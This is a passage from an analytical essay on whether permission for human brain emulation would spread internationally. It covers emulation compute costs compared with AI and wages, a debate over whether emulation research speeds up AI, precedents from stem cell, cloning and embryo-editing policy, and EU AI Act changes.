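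But 5,000 chips couldn't hold the brain, because the computer has to keep every synapse in memory, even idle ones. At 16 bytes each, the synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. An emulation that can learn needs about twice as much, since each synapse also has to store a trace of its recent activity. Storing these values at lower precision brings the total down to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the emulation would need about 44,000 chips, rounded to 40,000 in the analysis. The lower estimates of 20,000 and 10,000 chips depend on deleting many of the weakest synapses without damaging the mind, which nobody has shown to work in a detailed brain model.

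The cost of one subjective hour, meaning an hour as the emulation experiences it, is

C = (M / m) × p / s,

where M is the memory the emulation needs, m the memory of one chip, p the hourly rent for a chip and s the emulation's speed relative to real time. The analysis takes p as $2 and s as at most about 5.

The time needed to calculate the neurons limits how fast the simulation can run. It advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, calculating the neurons takes 11 microseconds per step. At five times real time, each step has to finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for the synapses and for communication between chips. At ten times real time, each step would have to finish within ten microseconds, which is too short even for the neurons. Hanson's typical emulation, a thousand times faster than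 a human, could not run on this hardware at any price.

Running an emulation at even five times real time would require much better software than anyone has written. Fudan University's human-sized network ran at least 65 times slower than real time on about 14,000 chips, even though it had simpler neurons than such an emulation and less than a third as many synapses. Reaching five times real time with the more detailed brain on 20,000 chips would require a speedup of several hundred times, though better chips would provide part of that.

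### From chips to wages

If an emulation runs at five times real time, an employer who pays $20,000 to $80,000 gets five hours of work. Each subjective hour then costs $4,000 to $16,000, or 40 to 160 times as much as hiring a person for $100 an hour. The $4,000 figure is slightly too low even on the analysis's own assumptions, because simulating the neurons costs about $4,600 per subjective hour however many chips share the work.

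Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The number of times an emulation's cost must halve to match the human wage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that cost to the wage. The table gives this number for the analysis's three cases.

| | Optimistic | Central | Pessimistic |
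|---|---|---|---|
| Memory needed | 1 petabyte | 2 petabytes | 3.5 petabytes |
| H100-equivalent chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost per hour of computer time | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost per subjective hour, at five times real time | $4,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Multiple of a $100 wage | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Halvings needed | 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Years, at 1.7 years per halving | 9 | 11 | 12 |

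Emulated work would therefore fall to the cost of human work between about 2035 and 2038. Epoch's margin of error puts the doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years, which widens the range to 7 to 17 years from now. If the emulation ran only at human speed, it would start out costing 200 to 800 times as much as human work and take 13 to 16 years to match it.

The trend may make emulation look cheaper than it would be, though. Epoch measures the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which for AI chips comes mostly from multiplying circuits that a brain model can't use. It also leaves out memory, which has recently become much more expensive. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, revenue from DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, rose 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 per cent, so the average price must have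 risen to about four and a half times what it was. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicts that memory will take 68 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47 per cent in 2026. TrendForce also expects prices for general-purpose DRAM to rise more slowly during 2027 but not to fall, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

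Rents have gone up too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By October 2026, several providers listed H100s at $3.99 to $5.97 an hour, according to the technology firm IntuitionLabs. Anyone renting 20,000 chips would presumably get a discount, but at $3.99 an hour every cost in the table would double, and the cost of an emulation would take another 1.7 years to fall to the level of human wages.

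Newer chips help less than their specifications suggest. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, so about 12,000 of them could hold the 3.5 petabytes that would fill 44,000 H100s. But each chip would then have to simulate 3.6 times as many neurons, so the emulation would run more slowly unless each chip was also 3.6 times as fast. The emulation would also still need the same amount of memory, which made up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 52 per cent at the start of 2024.

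A memory shortage lasting several years wouldn't change the conclusion, since nobody expects a human emulation before the 2040s. By then, the computers needed to run one may well cost less than employing a lawyer. Competition from people is therefore a temporary obstacle for emulated workers, and a much less serious one than competition from AI.

### The work that AI already does

Hanson's 1994 argument depended on AI remaining very hard to build. In late 2026 AI agents do a good deal of skilled work and are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, combines many tests into an index of ability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Other models have improved by 6 points a year.

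The analysis compares what an AI model and an emulated expert would each cost to write a 2,000-word memo. The model would use about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments by which companies price their models. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the memo would cost three to nine cents. If an emulated expert needed three hours, the same memo would cost $24,000 at the central estimate. The token count understates the cost of a model that reasons for a long time, because it uses many more tokens than appear in the memo, but even a thousand times as many would cost less than $100.

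When the price of computing halves, the costs of running an emulation and an AI both halve, so cheaper chips will not close this gap. Emulation can become cheaper relative to AI only through better software, and AI software is improving as well.

One way to lower the cost might be distillation, which means training an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation and then running the network instead. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ calculations a second might be enough to match what the brain does. An H100 can do roughly that many when fully used, so the cost could in principle fall to about $2 an hour. According to the analysis, a network could plausibly learn to imitate a person's next few seconds. Imitating how someone's beliefs and memories change over months might require running the full emulation for months to produce the training data, which would be expensive and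 perhaps cruel. Even a successful network would inherit any inefficiencies in human thinking, and it would have to compete with AI designed for the job.

This weakens the claim that permission would spread. A country that permits emulation gains the value of the emulated work minus the value of what AI could do for the same money. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a country that forbids emulation gives up nothing. The possible scale is also tiny at present. The analysis uses a forecast that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations if the chips were used for nothing else. The largest known data centre, which has 1.5 million according to Epoch, could run 75. At five times human speed, those 75 would do the work of 375 people, too few for any foreign government to change its laws to keep up.

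According to the analysis, AI will also speed up emulation research, as defenders of emulation can point out. If AI that could match human researchers appeared tomorrow, it might take over the experimental design and the proofreading, but laboratory-grown neurons would still need one to three months to mature, and researchers would still have to test the method on mice before they scanned a person. The analysis's estimate for the whole process is at least six months and probably more than a year. So human emulation could arrive long before the 2040s, but only in a world where AI could already do the jobs that emulations were meant to do. AI progress makes the claim's first condition, that emulation works, more likely to hold and the second, that it pays, less likely.

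### Do half-finished brains help AI?

Emulation research might also be useful by giving AI developers new ideas. A September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong treats this as a reason not to do the research at all. Its author thinks a complete human emulation would be very good for humanity, because it would have human values and might become intelligent enough to stop dangerous AI. But researchers can't produce one without first producing partial emulations, meaning anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron.

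AI companies could train these parts into something more capable and less human without understanding how they worked. For example, someone could copy an emulated mouse's cortex many times, connect the copies and train the result like any other neural network. The author therefore expects research to do harm anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the way to a human emulation, and thinks a project is far more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

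The post also considers some ways around the problem. Researchers could work in secret, but the project would probably leak. They could leave out the rules for how synapses change, which may be the most useful part for AI, but an emulation that can't learn would be about as useful as a chatbot. They could use machine learning to fill in whatever they failed to measure, but that would make the emulation less human and show AI companies how to do the same.

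Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom the post cites, agreed in the comments that an unspecified emulation project would probably do more harm than good, though he called this a weakly held guess. He disagreed with the post about connectomes. He thinks AI developers would most like to copy the cortex, which in his view runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he expects a complete wiring diagram to add little. The diagram would also be a snapshot, which might show what an animal knows but not how it learns.

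Byrnes wants a map of the wiring in a different part of the brain, which he calls the "Steering Subsystem". It produces innate drives such as loneliness and compassion, and consists of a few thousand unusual groups of neurons. He estimates scientists work out about ten of these groups a year, and a connectome would show which ones to study first. He hopes this would help people design AI that cares about others, and he thinks the small risk of speeding up AI is worth taking.

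The post's author was unsure about connectomes, but replied that AI safety researchers have often told themselves their work would improve safety more than AI's abilities, and have often been wrong. Byrnes answered that this is a good reason to be sceptical of such arguments, but not to reject them without considering them. He is right, and his distinction between the cortex and the innate drives is more useful than a single judgment on all emulation research.

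The April analysis gives a reason to doubt that much is at stake. Its author looked for major advances in AI that came from neuroscience, found almost none in recent years, and calculated that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The post's author argues that neuroscience has contributed little because it hasn't got very far. That may be true, but the danger also depends on brains having some important ability that AI still lacks when the research succeeds, and this becomes less likely as AI improves without help from brains.

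If partial emulations turned out to be valuable, governments would have a motive to fund brain research. The post mentions a company called Flourish that has $500 million and hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". But this research wouldn't require legalising human emulation, because the benefit would come from models of mice or of small pieces of human tissue.

### Who would still want one

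Cheaper AI can't replace emulation for some purposes, most clearly survival, because some people hope to live on as emulations. At the central estimate, each subjective year would cost about $70 million. Halving that cost ten times would bring it down to about $70,000, which would take 17 years at Epoch's rate. Dying people might travel to a country that permits emulation, and their families might ask their own government why they had to. This motive could plausibly change the law in a democracy, but the new law wouldn't have to let anyone hire out copies. The technology would also have to preserve a particular person, which Schons doesn't expect the first human emulation to do.

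Trust is a weaker motive. A government that didn't trust AI with its secrets or weapons might prefer copies of an official it had known for years. Running one copy for a year would cost about $350 million at the central estimate, so a large defence budget could cover a handful. But according to the analysis, the copies probably wouldn't deserve that trust. Common drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change how people think, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might be "effectively drunk or insane". Governments can also have people they trust supervise AI, which doesn't require killing anyone to make a copy. A government that still wanted emulated officials could exempt its own agencies from the ban.

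Asimov Press argues that emulations would be useful to scientists because they would combine the realism of a living brain with the convenience of a computer model, which researchers can stop, alter and run again. That is a good argument for permitting research on emulations of both mice and people, but it is not a reason to permit emulated workers.

The economic motive would return if AI stopped improving, or governments halted its development, before it could do most jobs. The analysis considers an international halt and gives a rough guess of a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that politics would allow a halt, or 1 per cent for both. Those numbers are little more than placeholders, and they concern safety, not profit. But a halt that lasted decades would bring back the situation Hanson assumed in 1994. A country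 bound by such an agreement would then have a strong incentive to permit emulation, and could argue that the agreement didn't cover its new workers because they were people.

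## Stem cells, cloning and gene-edited babies: did permission spread?

No government has yet had to decide whether to follow another in permitting emulated workers. But since 2001 many governments have faced a similar choice about stem cells, cloning and the editing of human embryos, often amid warnings that talent and profits would go to countries with looser rules. Their decisions are evidence about the claim's sixth condition, that countries that forbid emulation respond by changing their own law.

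A case supports the claim only if a government relaxed its rules after another country had, and did so at least partly for fear of losing out. Timing alone is not enough, since the country's own patients may have asked for the change.

### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any type of tissue. Researchers hope to use them to replace cells lost to diseases such as Parkinson's. Starting a new "line", a culture that keeps dividing in the laboratory, normally destroys the embryo, which many people regard as killing. American scientists derived the first human lines in 1998. A company paid for the work, because Congress had barred federal money from research that destroys embryos.

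Britain was the first big scientific power to change its law in response. It had allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old since 1990, but only into subjects such as infertility, miscarriage and genetic disease. In August 2000 a government expert group recommended also allowing research into treatments for other diseases. The House of Commons agreed in December by 366 votes to 174, according to New Humanist. In January 2001 the House of Lords voted by 212 to 92 against waiting for a committee to study the matter, according to UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2000* (2001), and the rules took effect at the end of the month. In a debate later that year, Lord Hunt, the minister who had taken the rules through the Lords, made an argument for them based on patients rather than foreign rivals. He said they mattered to hundreds of thousands of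 people whose only hope of a cure was medical research (UK Parliament, 2001).

The United States then moved in the opposite direction. In August 2000 its National Institutes of Health had announced that it would fund work on new lines if private money had paid to derive them. But on 9 August 2001, six months after Britain's rules took effect, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to lines that already existed. Deriving new ones with private or state money remained legal. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) describes the complaints that followed. Bush had spoken of more than 60 eligible lines, but five years later only 21 had approval, and scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which makes them harder to use in patients.

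Supporters of the research warned that American scientists would leave. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* calls this one of their most persuasive arguments. Their best-known example was Roger Pedersen, who left San Francisco for Britain in 2001, although he had decided to go before Bush announced the policy. In 2006 Congress voted to lift the limits, but Bush vetoed the bill. President Barack Obama lifted them in March 2009, warning that scientists leave for countries that will sponsor their work and that those countries might surge ahead.

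So the White House accepted the argument from competition, but only eight years after Britain acted, and under a new president who had other reasons to agree. Obama's order also did little more than restore the plan of August 2000, and the federal government still can't pay for destroying embryos.

Germany changed its rules even less. It bans the production of embryonic stem cell lines, but a 2002 law let scientists import lines that existed before 1 January of that year. The German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of academic science, argued that this date cut German researchers off from better lines and from international projects. In 2008 parliament moved it to 1 May 2007, as *Globalization of Stem Cell Science* notes. The new date had already passed, so no one could destroy an embryo to supply German laboratories. Germany could therefore use newer lines made in countries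 that allowed their production while keeping its own ban, much as a country that forbids brain emulation might buy emulated work from abroad.

Singapore came closer to what the claim predicts. Its government wanted a biotechnology industry, and in 2002 its advisers recommended allowing research on embryos up to 14 days old, the same limit as Britain's. The government also recruited well-known foreign scientists, including Alan Colman, a British scientist who helped clone Dolly the sheep. But British scientists already had permission at home, so Singapore must have attracted them mainly with money and laboratories.

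### American states compete

Competition was strongest inside the United States, where a scientist can move to a more welcoming state without a visa. In November 2004 Californians voted by 59 to 41 per cent to spend $3 billion on stem cell research over ten years. The campaign had commissioned a study that predicted the state would gain $6.4 billion to $12.6 billion from higher tax revenue and lower health costs.

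New Jersey had committed a smaller sum five months earlier. Three more states followed within two years of California's vote. Connecticut committed $100 million over ten years in June 2005, Illinois $10 million in July, and Maryland up to $15 million in April 2006. A study for New Jersey predicted that a further $380 million would bring the state as much as $1.4 billion. These states were openly competing for scientists and companies.

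However, the states were mostly competing with subsidies. The research was legal in California before the vote, so the states that followed were copying its spending more than its permission. States that objected to the research on moral grounds generally kept their restrictions. Levine counted 26 states with rules that might hinder the work, and at least ten considered new ones in 2006. Michigan passed a law that year clarifying that its economic growth incentives did not apply to embryonic stem cell research. But Michigan and Iowa later switched from restricting the research to supporting it, so they are the best American examples of permission spreading.

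### Did scientists and money move?

In 2005 Levine surveyed American stem cell scientists and found that 34 per cent of those who ran their own laboratories thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 per cent of other biomedical scientists. Working in a restrictive state raised a stem cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by about one point on a ten-point scale. Yet when he asked what would matter most in choosing a new job, 37 per cent of laboratory heads picked a strong network of collaborators and only 15 per cent picked state funding.

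Far fewer scientists moved than said they might. Their publication addresses show only a brief rise in moves abroad around 2003, too small to rule out chance. California had more success attracting them. Among embryonic stem cell scientists who moved to a new city, the share who chose California rose from about 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006, then fell to 7 per cent, the same as for other life scientists. Capitol Weekly reported in 2006 that a third of these scientists' job offers within the United States came from California, though critics replied that the state would probably have led the field anyway.

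A permissive law isn't enough to attract foreigners. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policies helped predict which countries these scientists preferred, but that China appealed mainly to Americans of Chinese origin.

Research moved between countries more easily than researchers did. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared papers citing early stem cell breakthroughs with papers on RNA interference, an equally new but uncontroversial technique for silencing genes. They estimated that American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below what it would otherwise have been. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. It then shrank because elite universities found other money and Americans worked with partners in other countries.

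In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues found no significant overall loss. They sorted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells by their authors' countries, and did the same for two fields that the restrictions did not cover. The table gives each group's share of the papers.

| Authors' country | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
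|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with constrained rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two results differ partly because the teams counted different things. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, point out that the United States seems to decline when counting papers that cite the first breakthrough, but not when counting papers that derive or use the cells. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found that the American contribution stayed high.

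Moon and Cho did find a clear American loss in one area, deriving new lines, which Bush had refused to fund. The American share of papers on this work fell from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 14 per cent in 2002–2005, while China, South Korea and Britain gained. But these percentages fit just two American entries out of eight in the first period and five out of 36 in the second, so a few more papers would have changed the shares substantially.

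The bottom row of the table matters most for the claim about emulation. Countries that restricted the research itself, and not just its funding, had less than half their usual share of the field, and most of them kept their restrictions anyway. They lost little by doing so. Germany's scientists wrote 74 papers, about 4 per cent of the total, and would have written about 150 if they had done as well as in other stem cell research, a difference of about six papers a year.

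Restrictions in one country also encouraged investment in others. Vakili and colleagues quote interviewees in China, India and Brazil who said American reluctance gave them "a real chance to make a difference in the field". Singapore produced 4 per cent of the papers on embryonic stem cells but only 1 per cent of those on other stem cells. A country gains most from permitting research while its rivals forbid it, so this kind of competition gives latecomers little reason to follow.

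The evidence on private money is more alarming for countries with restrictions, but also less reliable. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, counted new cell therapies that companies moved into trials. In 2002 American companies started 26 and foreign companies five. In 2005 American companies started ten and foreign companies 24, but by 2006 American companies were ahead again. Huang and Jong attribute the fall to Bush's limits and the recovery to state programmes such as California's. The timing doesn't fit their explanation of the recovery well, because lawsuits had delayed California's money and its first grants, worth $12 million, went out only in April 2006. Also, 43 per cent of the projects in their main analysis used the patient's own cells, which Bush's limits did not cover.

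### Cloned babies

Reproductive cloning means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. It became a practical possibility in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Within a few years, several governments banned human cloning, including some of the most eager supporters of stem cell research.

Britain briefly permitted cloning by accident. In November 2001 a court ruled that the country's 1990 law on embryos did not cover cloned ones. No clinic took advantage of the gap, and Parliament closed it in less than three weeks by making it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. Singapore passed its own ban in 2004, while it was recruiting stem cell scientists. Both countries still let researchers clone embryos to obtain cells.

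Governments never agreed on a binding treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty that would have banned only reproductive cloning. The United States and many Catholic countries wanted to ban cloning for research too, and after more than three years of argument the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. It passed in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, China, South Korea and Singapore voted against it because it seemed to condemn research cloning, though all four opposed cloning babies.

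The failure of the treaty made little difference. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning. Some states ban it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, says anyone who tried it would need the agency's approval. In 2002 a company run by a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof. More than two decades later, no country is known for cloning people, and no government has complained of falling behind.

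No race to clone people started because there was so little to gain. It took 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, and cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, so trying to clone people would probably have caused many miscarriages and deaths. Infertile couples could use donated eggs or sperm instead. An employer would gain nothing from cloning a brilliant lawyer, because the clone would take more than 20 years to raise and educate and might choose another career. By contrast, Hanson's emulated lawyer can start work the day somebody copies her.

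### Changes that children inherit

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' genes into an egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria from another woman. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's DNA on to her own children.

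In February 2015, Britain became the first country to approve mitochondrial donation by law. Australia followed in 2022 with Maeve's Law, named after a girl with mitochondrial disease whose family had campaigned for it. Permission spread in this case, but Australia copied Britain's licensing system without treating Britain as a rival. Supporters in both countries argued mainly that affected families should be able to have healthy children of their own. Neither country had much business to lose, since few women in either need the treatment each year.

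The United States hasn't followed. Congress adds a rider to its annual spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any trial in which a pregnancy would begin with a genetically altered embryo. Clinics responded by going abroad. In 2016, a New York doctor produced the first baby by this type of method by carrying out the treatment in Mexico. In November 2026 STAT, a medical news site, reported that clinics in countries with little regulation now routinely sell "three-person IVF" to visitors. Congress has kept the rider despite a decade of such travel.

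Editing an embryo's own genes is more controversial. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. China's government could have sought a lead in genetic enhancement, since it had the only scientist in the world who had tried it. Instead a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. In 2021 China tightened its law, making it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. In Russia the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, and the health ministry called the idea premature. No country loosened its law to catch up with China.

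American companies have since started looking for places that would let them try. In *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported that a San Francisco company called Preventive was working towards the birth of an edited baby and had identified an interested couple with a genetic disease. Its investors include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to Business Standard (2025), Preventive has raised about $30 million and says it won't begin human trials until it has established that editing is safe. The company has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Long, one of the three reporters, told KQED that embryo editing is legal there, but Business Standard mentions only permission for research, which might not extend to starting a pregnancy.

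A second company, Bootstrap Bio, planned to begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to a news report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) says the site is Próspera, an economic zone known for loose rules on clinical studies, and that the trials under discussion would edit the genes of adults.

The biotechnology entrepreneur Cathy Tie's company, Origin Genomics, announced in March 2026 that it would operate only in the United States. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company hopes to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks. Tie's previous company, which closed that month, had campaigned to change the rider. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the ban might be lifted because the Trump administration favoured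 deregulation and fertility treatment. Those reasons are domestic and would apply even if no other country allowed editing.

These are all examples of jurisdiction shopping, which may yet lead to the birth of a gene-edited baby. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded another biotechnology company, told a conference in Berkeley that with enough money somebody could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. So far, no government has said that losing companies to other countries forces it to allow edited babies.

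The companies also face a restriction that applies across borders. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses two of the most precise editing methods, and its written licences forbid using them to make inherited changes in people. A firm that held the patents on an essential step in brain scanning could place similar limits on emulation by its customers in any country.

### What separated spread from restraint

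The table compares the four technologies on the features that seem most likely to explain the different outcomes.

| | Embryonic stem cells | Reproductive cloning | Mitochondrial donation | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for a permitting economy | Some research jobs, perhaps an industry | Almost none | Very small | Very small for disease, unknown for enhancement |
| Medical benefit | Hoped for, for millions of patients | Almost none | Clear, for a few families | Clear, for very few couples |
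| Public revulsion | Strong in some countries | Strong almost everywhere | Moderate | Strong, but weaker for serious disease |
| Travel for the service | Mostly scientists, not patients | No reliable service | Yes | Not yet |
| Did permission spread? | Partly, over about eight years | No, bans spread | To Australia, after seven years | Not so far |

Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of each feature, but medical benefit fits the outcomes best. Permission spread when governments could point to patients who needed help. Mitochondrial donation spread even though there was almost no money in it, so economic gain isn't necessary for permission to spread.

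Embryo editing has a much weaker medical case, because couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Undark cites an analysis of 19 genetic diseases, which estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples who would pass the disease to every embryo. Preventive's founder has suggested that editing might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, a dozen births would bring in $60,000 a year, too little to persuade any government to change its law. Berry has concluded that editing is useful only for enhancement, which is also the use that most troubles the public.

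Public revulsion is hard to measure. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Revulsion can also fade. Many people were horrified by in vitro fertilisation when the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978, but by 2023 it accounted for 2.6 per cent of American births. Governments came to accept it mainly because their citizens wanted children. They could come to accept emulation too if enough families wanted it for dying relatives.

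Travel abroad can protect a ban or undermine it. Civio's *Spain, Czechia, Denmark and Belgium are the meccas of reproductive tourism* (2021) describes thousands of Europeans who go abroad for fertility treatment that their own countries restrict or ration, some with large loans. People who can afford the trip have less reason to lobby against the restrictions at home, but they return with children and a story that voters sympathise with. France opened fertility treatment to single women and lesbian couples in 2021, after many had spent years travelling to Belgium and Spain for it. Firms that bought emulated work from abroad would have no such story, so easy access to that work would probably protect a ban on emulation more than undermine it.

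Finally, a substitute can make permission less urgent. In 2006 scientists in Kyoto reported that they could turn ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells without using an embryo, and the next year they did the same with human cells. Vakili and colleagues classed Japan as constrained. Research on embryonic cells continued, but governments with strict rules could now support much of the same medicine without changing those rules. Ordinary AI, which already exists, could likewise make permission less urgent for countries that forbid emulation.

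### A much larger prize

None of these technologies promised to multiply a country's workforce. When California's voters approved the stem cell money, the campaign's highest estimate of the total benefit was $12.6 billion, less than 1 per cent of the state's annual output of about $1.6 trillion. Hanson's emulation economy could add that much in a few hours.

Editing embryos for intelligence comes closest to a technology that would make a whole country more productive. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped organise the Berkeley conference, told Undark that he hopes a cleverer generation could keep AI from destroying the world. But many genes and the environment shape intelligence, so experts doubt that editing would raise it much. The children would also need about two decades to grow up, so a rival government would have time to wait for the results.

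Governments' restraint is therefore weak evidence of what they would do about emulation. Germany could keep its ban and lose only a few papers a year. Revulsion against emulation might well be stronger than it was against stem cell research, since making a copy would destroy a human brain and might create a person whom others could own, but a country that banned emulation could also lose thousands of times more than Germany did. Stem cells had the most money at stake of the four technologies, and governments argued about competition most in that case. This slightly favours Shulman's view that a large enough advantage would make other nations give way.

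Australia took seven years to follow Britain, Germany took about as long to move its import date, and the United States took eight years to lift its funding limits. A country that permitted emulation and grew by 10 per cent a year would leave its rivals time for such delays, but one that grew as fast as Hanson expects could overtake them all within months, a deadline no parliament faced when it debated stem cells or cloning.

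## AI regulation under international competition

Governments expect AI to bring in far more money than stem cells or edited embryos, and many think their military strength also depends on AI. If fear of falling behind makes governments drop rules they believe in, the effect should be visible in their AI laws.

### How strict and lax rules spread

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats rule-making under international competition as a game between governments and companies. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or look for ways round the rules, and the government either tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Companies that find the rules too burdensome can leave, as Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship.

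When several countries are involved, regulatory competition begins, and companies play one government off against another. A government that regulates more strictly than its neighbours may lose companies to them. If it insists that everyone follow its own rules, it may lose access to products made for a world market. Companies can also "capture" a regulator, getting it to serve them instead of the public. Lancieri and colleagues think technology companies did this to Ireland's privacy regulator and so escaped much of European privacy law.

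Competition between countries over AI regulation can end in four ways. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or negotiate common rules, most likely in groups with similar interests. They may insist on their own rules so firmly that companies have to build a separate product for each market. Or one large market may set the standard for everybody, which is known as the Brussels effect. Strict rules spread when the market is too valuable to leave and making a separate version for it would cost more than following its rules everywhere. After the European Union required USB-C chargers, Apple adopted them worldwide. But Apple and Meta have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, and Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmented rules for AI.

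If one country's permission to emulate human brains forced others to follow, countries would converge on permission, which is not one of the four outcomes. Lancieri and colleagues call convergence on lax rules the "real and ultimate risk", but they expect it to come from lobbying by companies. Lobbying could cause this convergence even if no government feared another.

A ban on emulation would be hard to spread through the Brussels effect. Nobody can tell from a finished contract whether a person, an AI or an emulation wrote it, whereas anyone can see which charger a phone takes. A firm could also use emulations for customers in permitting countries and other workers for everyone else, at little extra cost. A large market that refused emulated work would reduce the permitting country's profits but would give firms little reason to stop using emulations elsewhere.

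### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. Its "high-risk" uses include AI in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and in products such as medical devices. The act allows these uses if they meet conditions on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate duties. The act applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains.

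In November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules applied, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out changes called the digital omnibus on AI. Parliament and the member states amended the proposal and passed it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk deadline. The table compares the main changes.

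| | Original act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | From August 2026 | Once standards are ready | From December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2027 | Once standards are ready | From August 2028 |
| Registering systems in high-risk areas that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Required | No longer required | Required, with less information |
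| Teaching staff about AI | Companies must ensure they know enough | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

Parliament and the member states restored some of what the Commission wanted to remove, and added two bans. They also loosened one rule the Commission had not proposed to change, by moving AI in machinery out of most of the act and into the separate law on machine safety. That law must include comparable requirements by August 2028.

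The delay will have some permanent effects. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The 16-month postponement gives companies more time to bring such exempt systems to market.

The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed in the same way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The National Law Review warned companies against treating the omnibus as a broad pause. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to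 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

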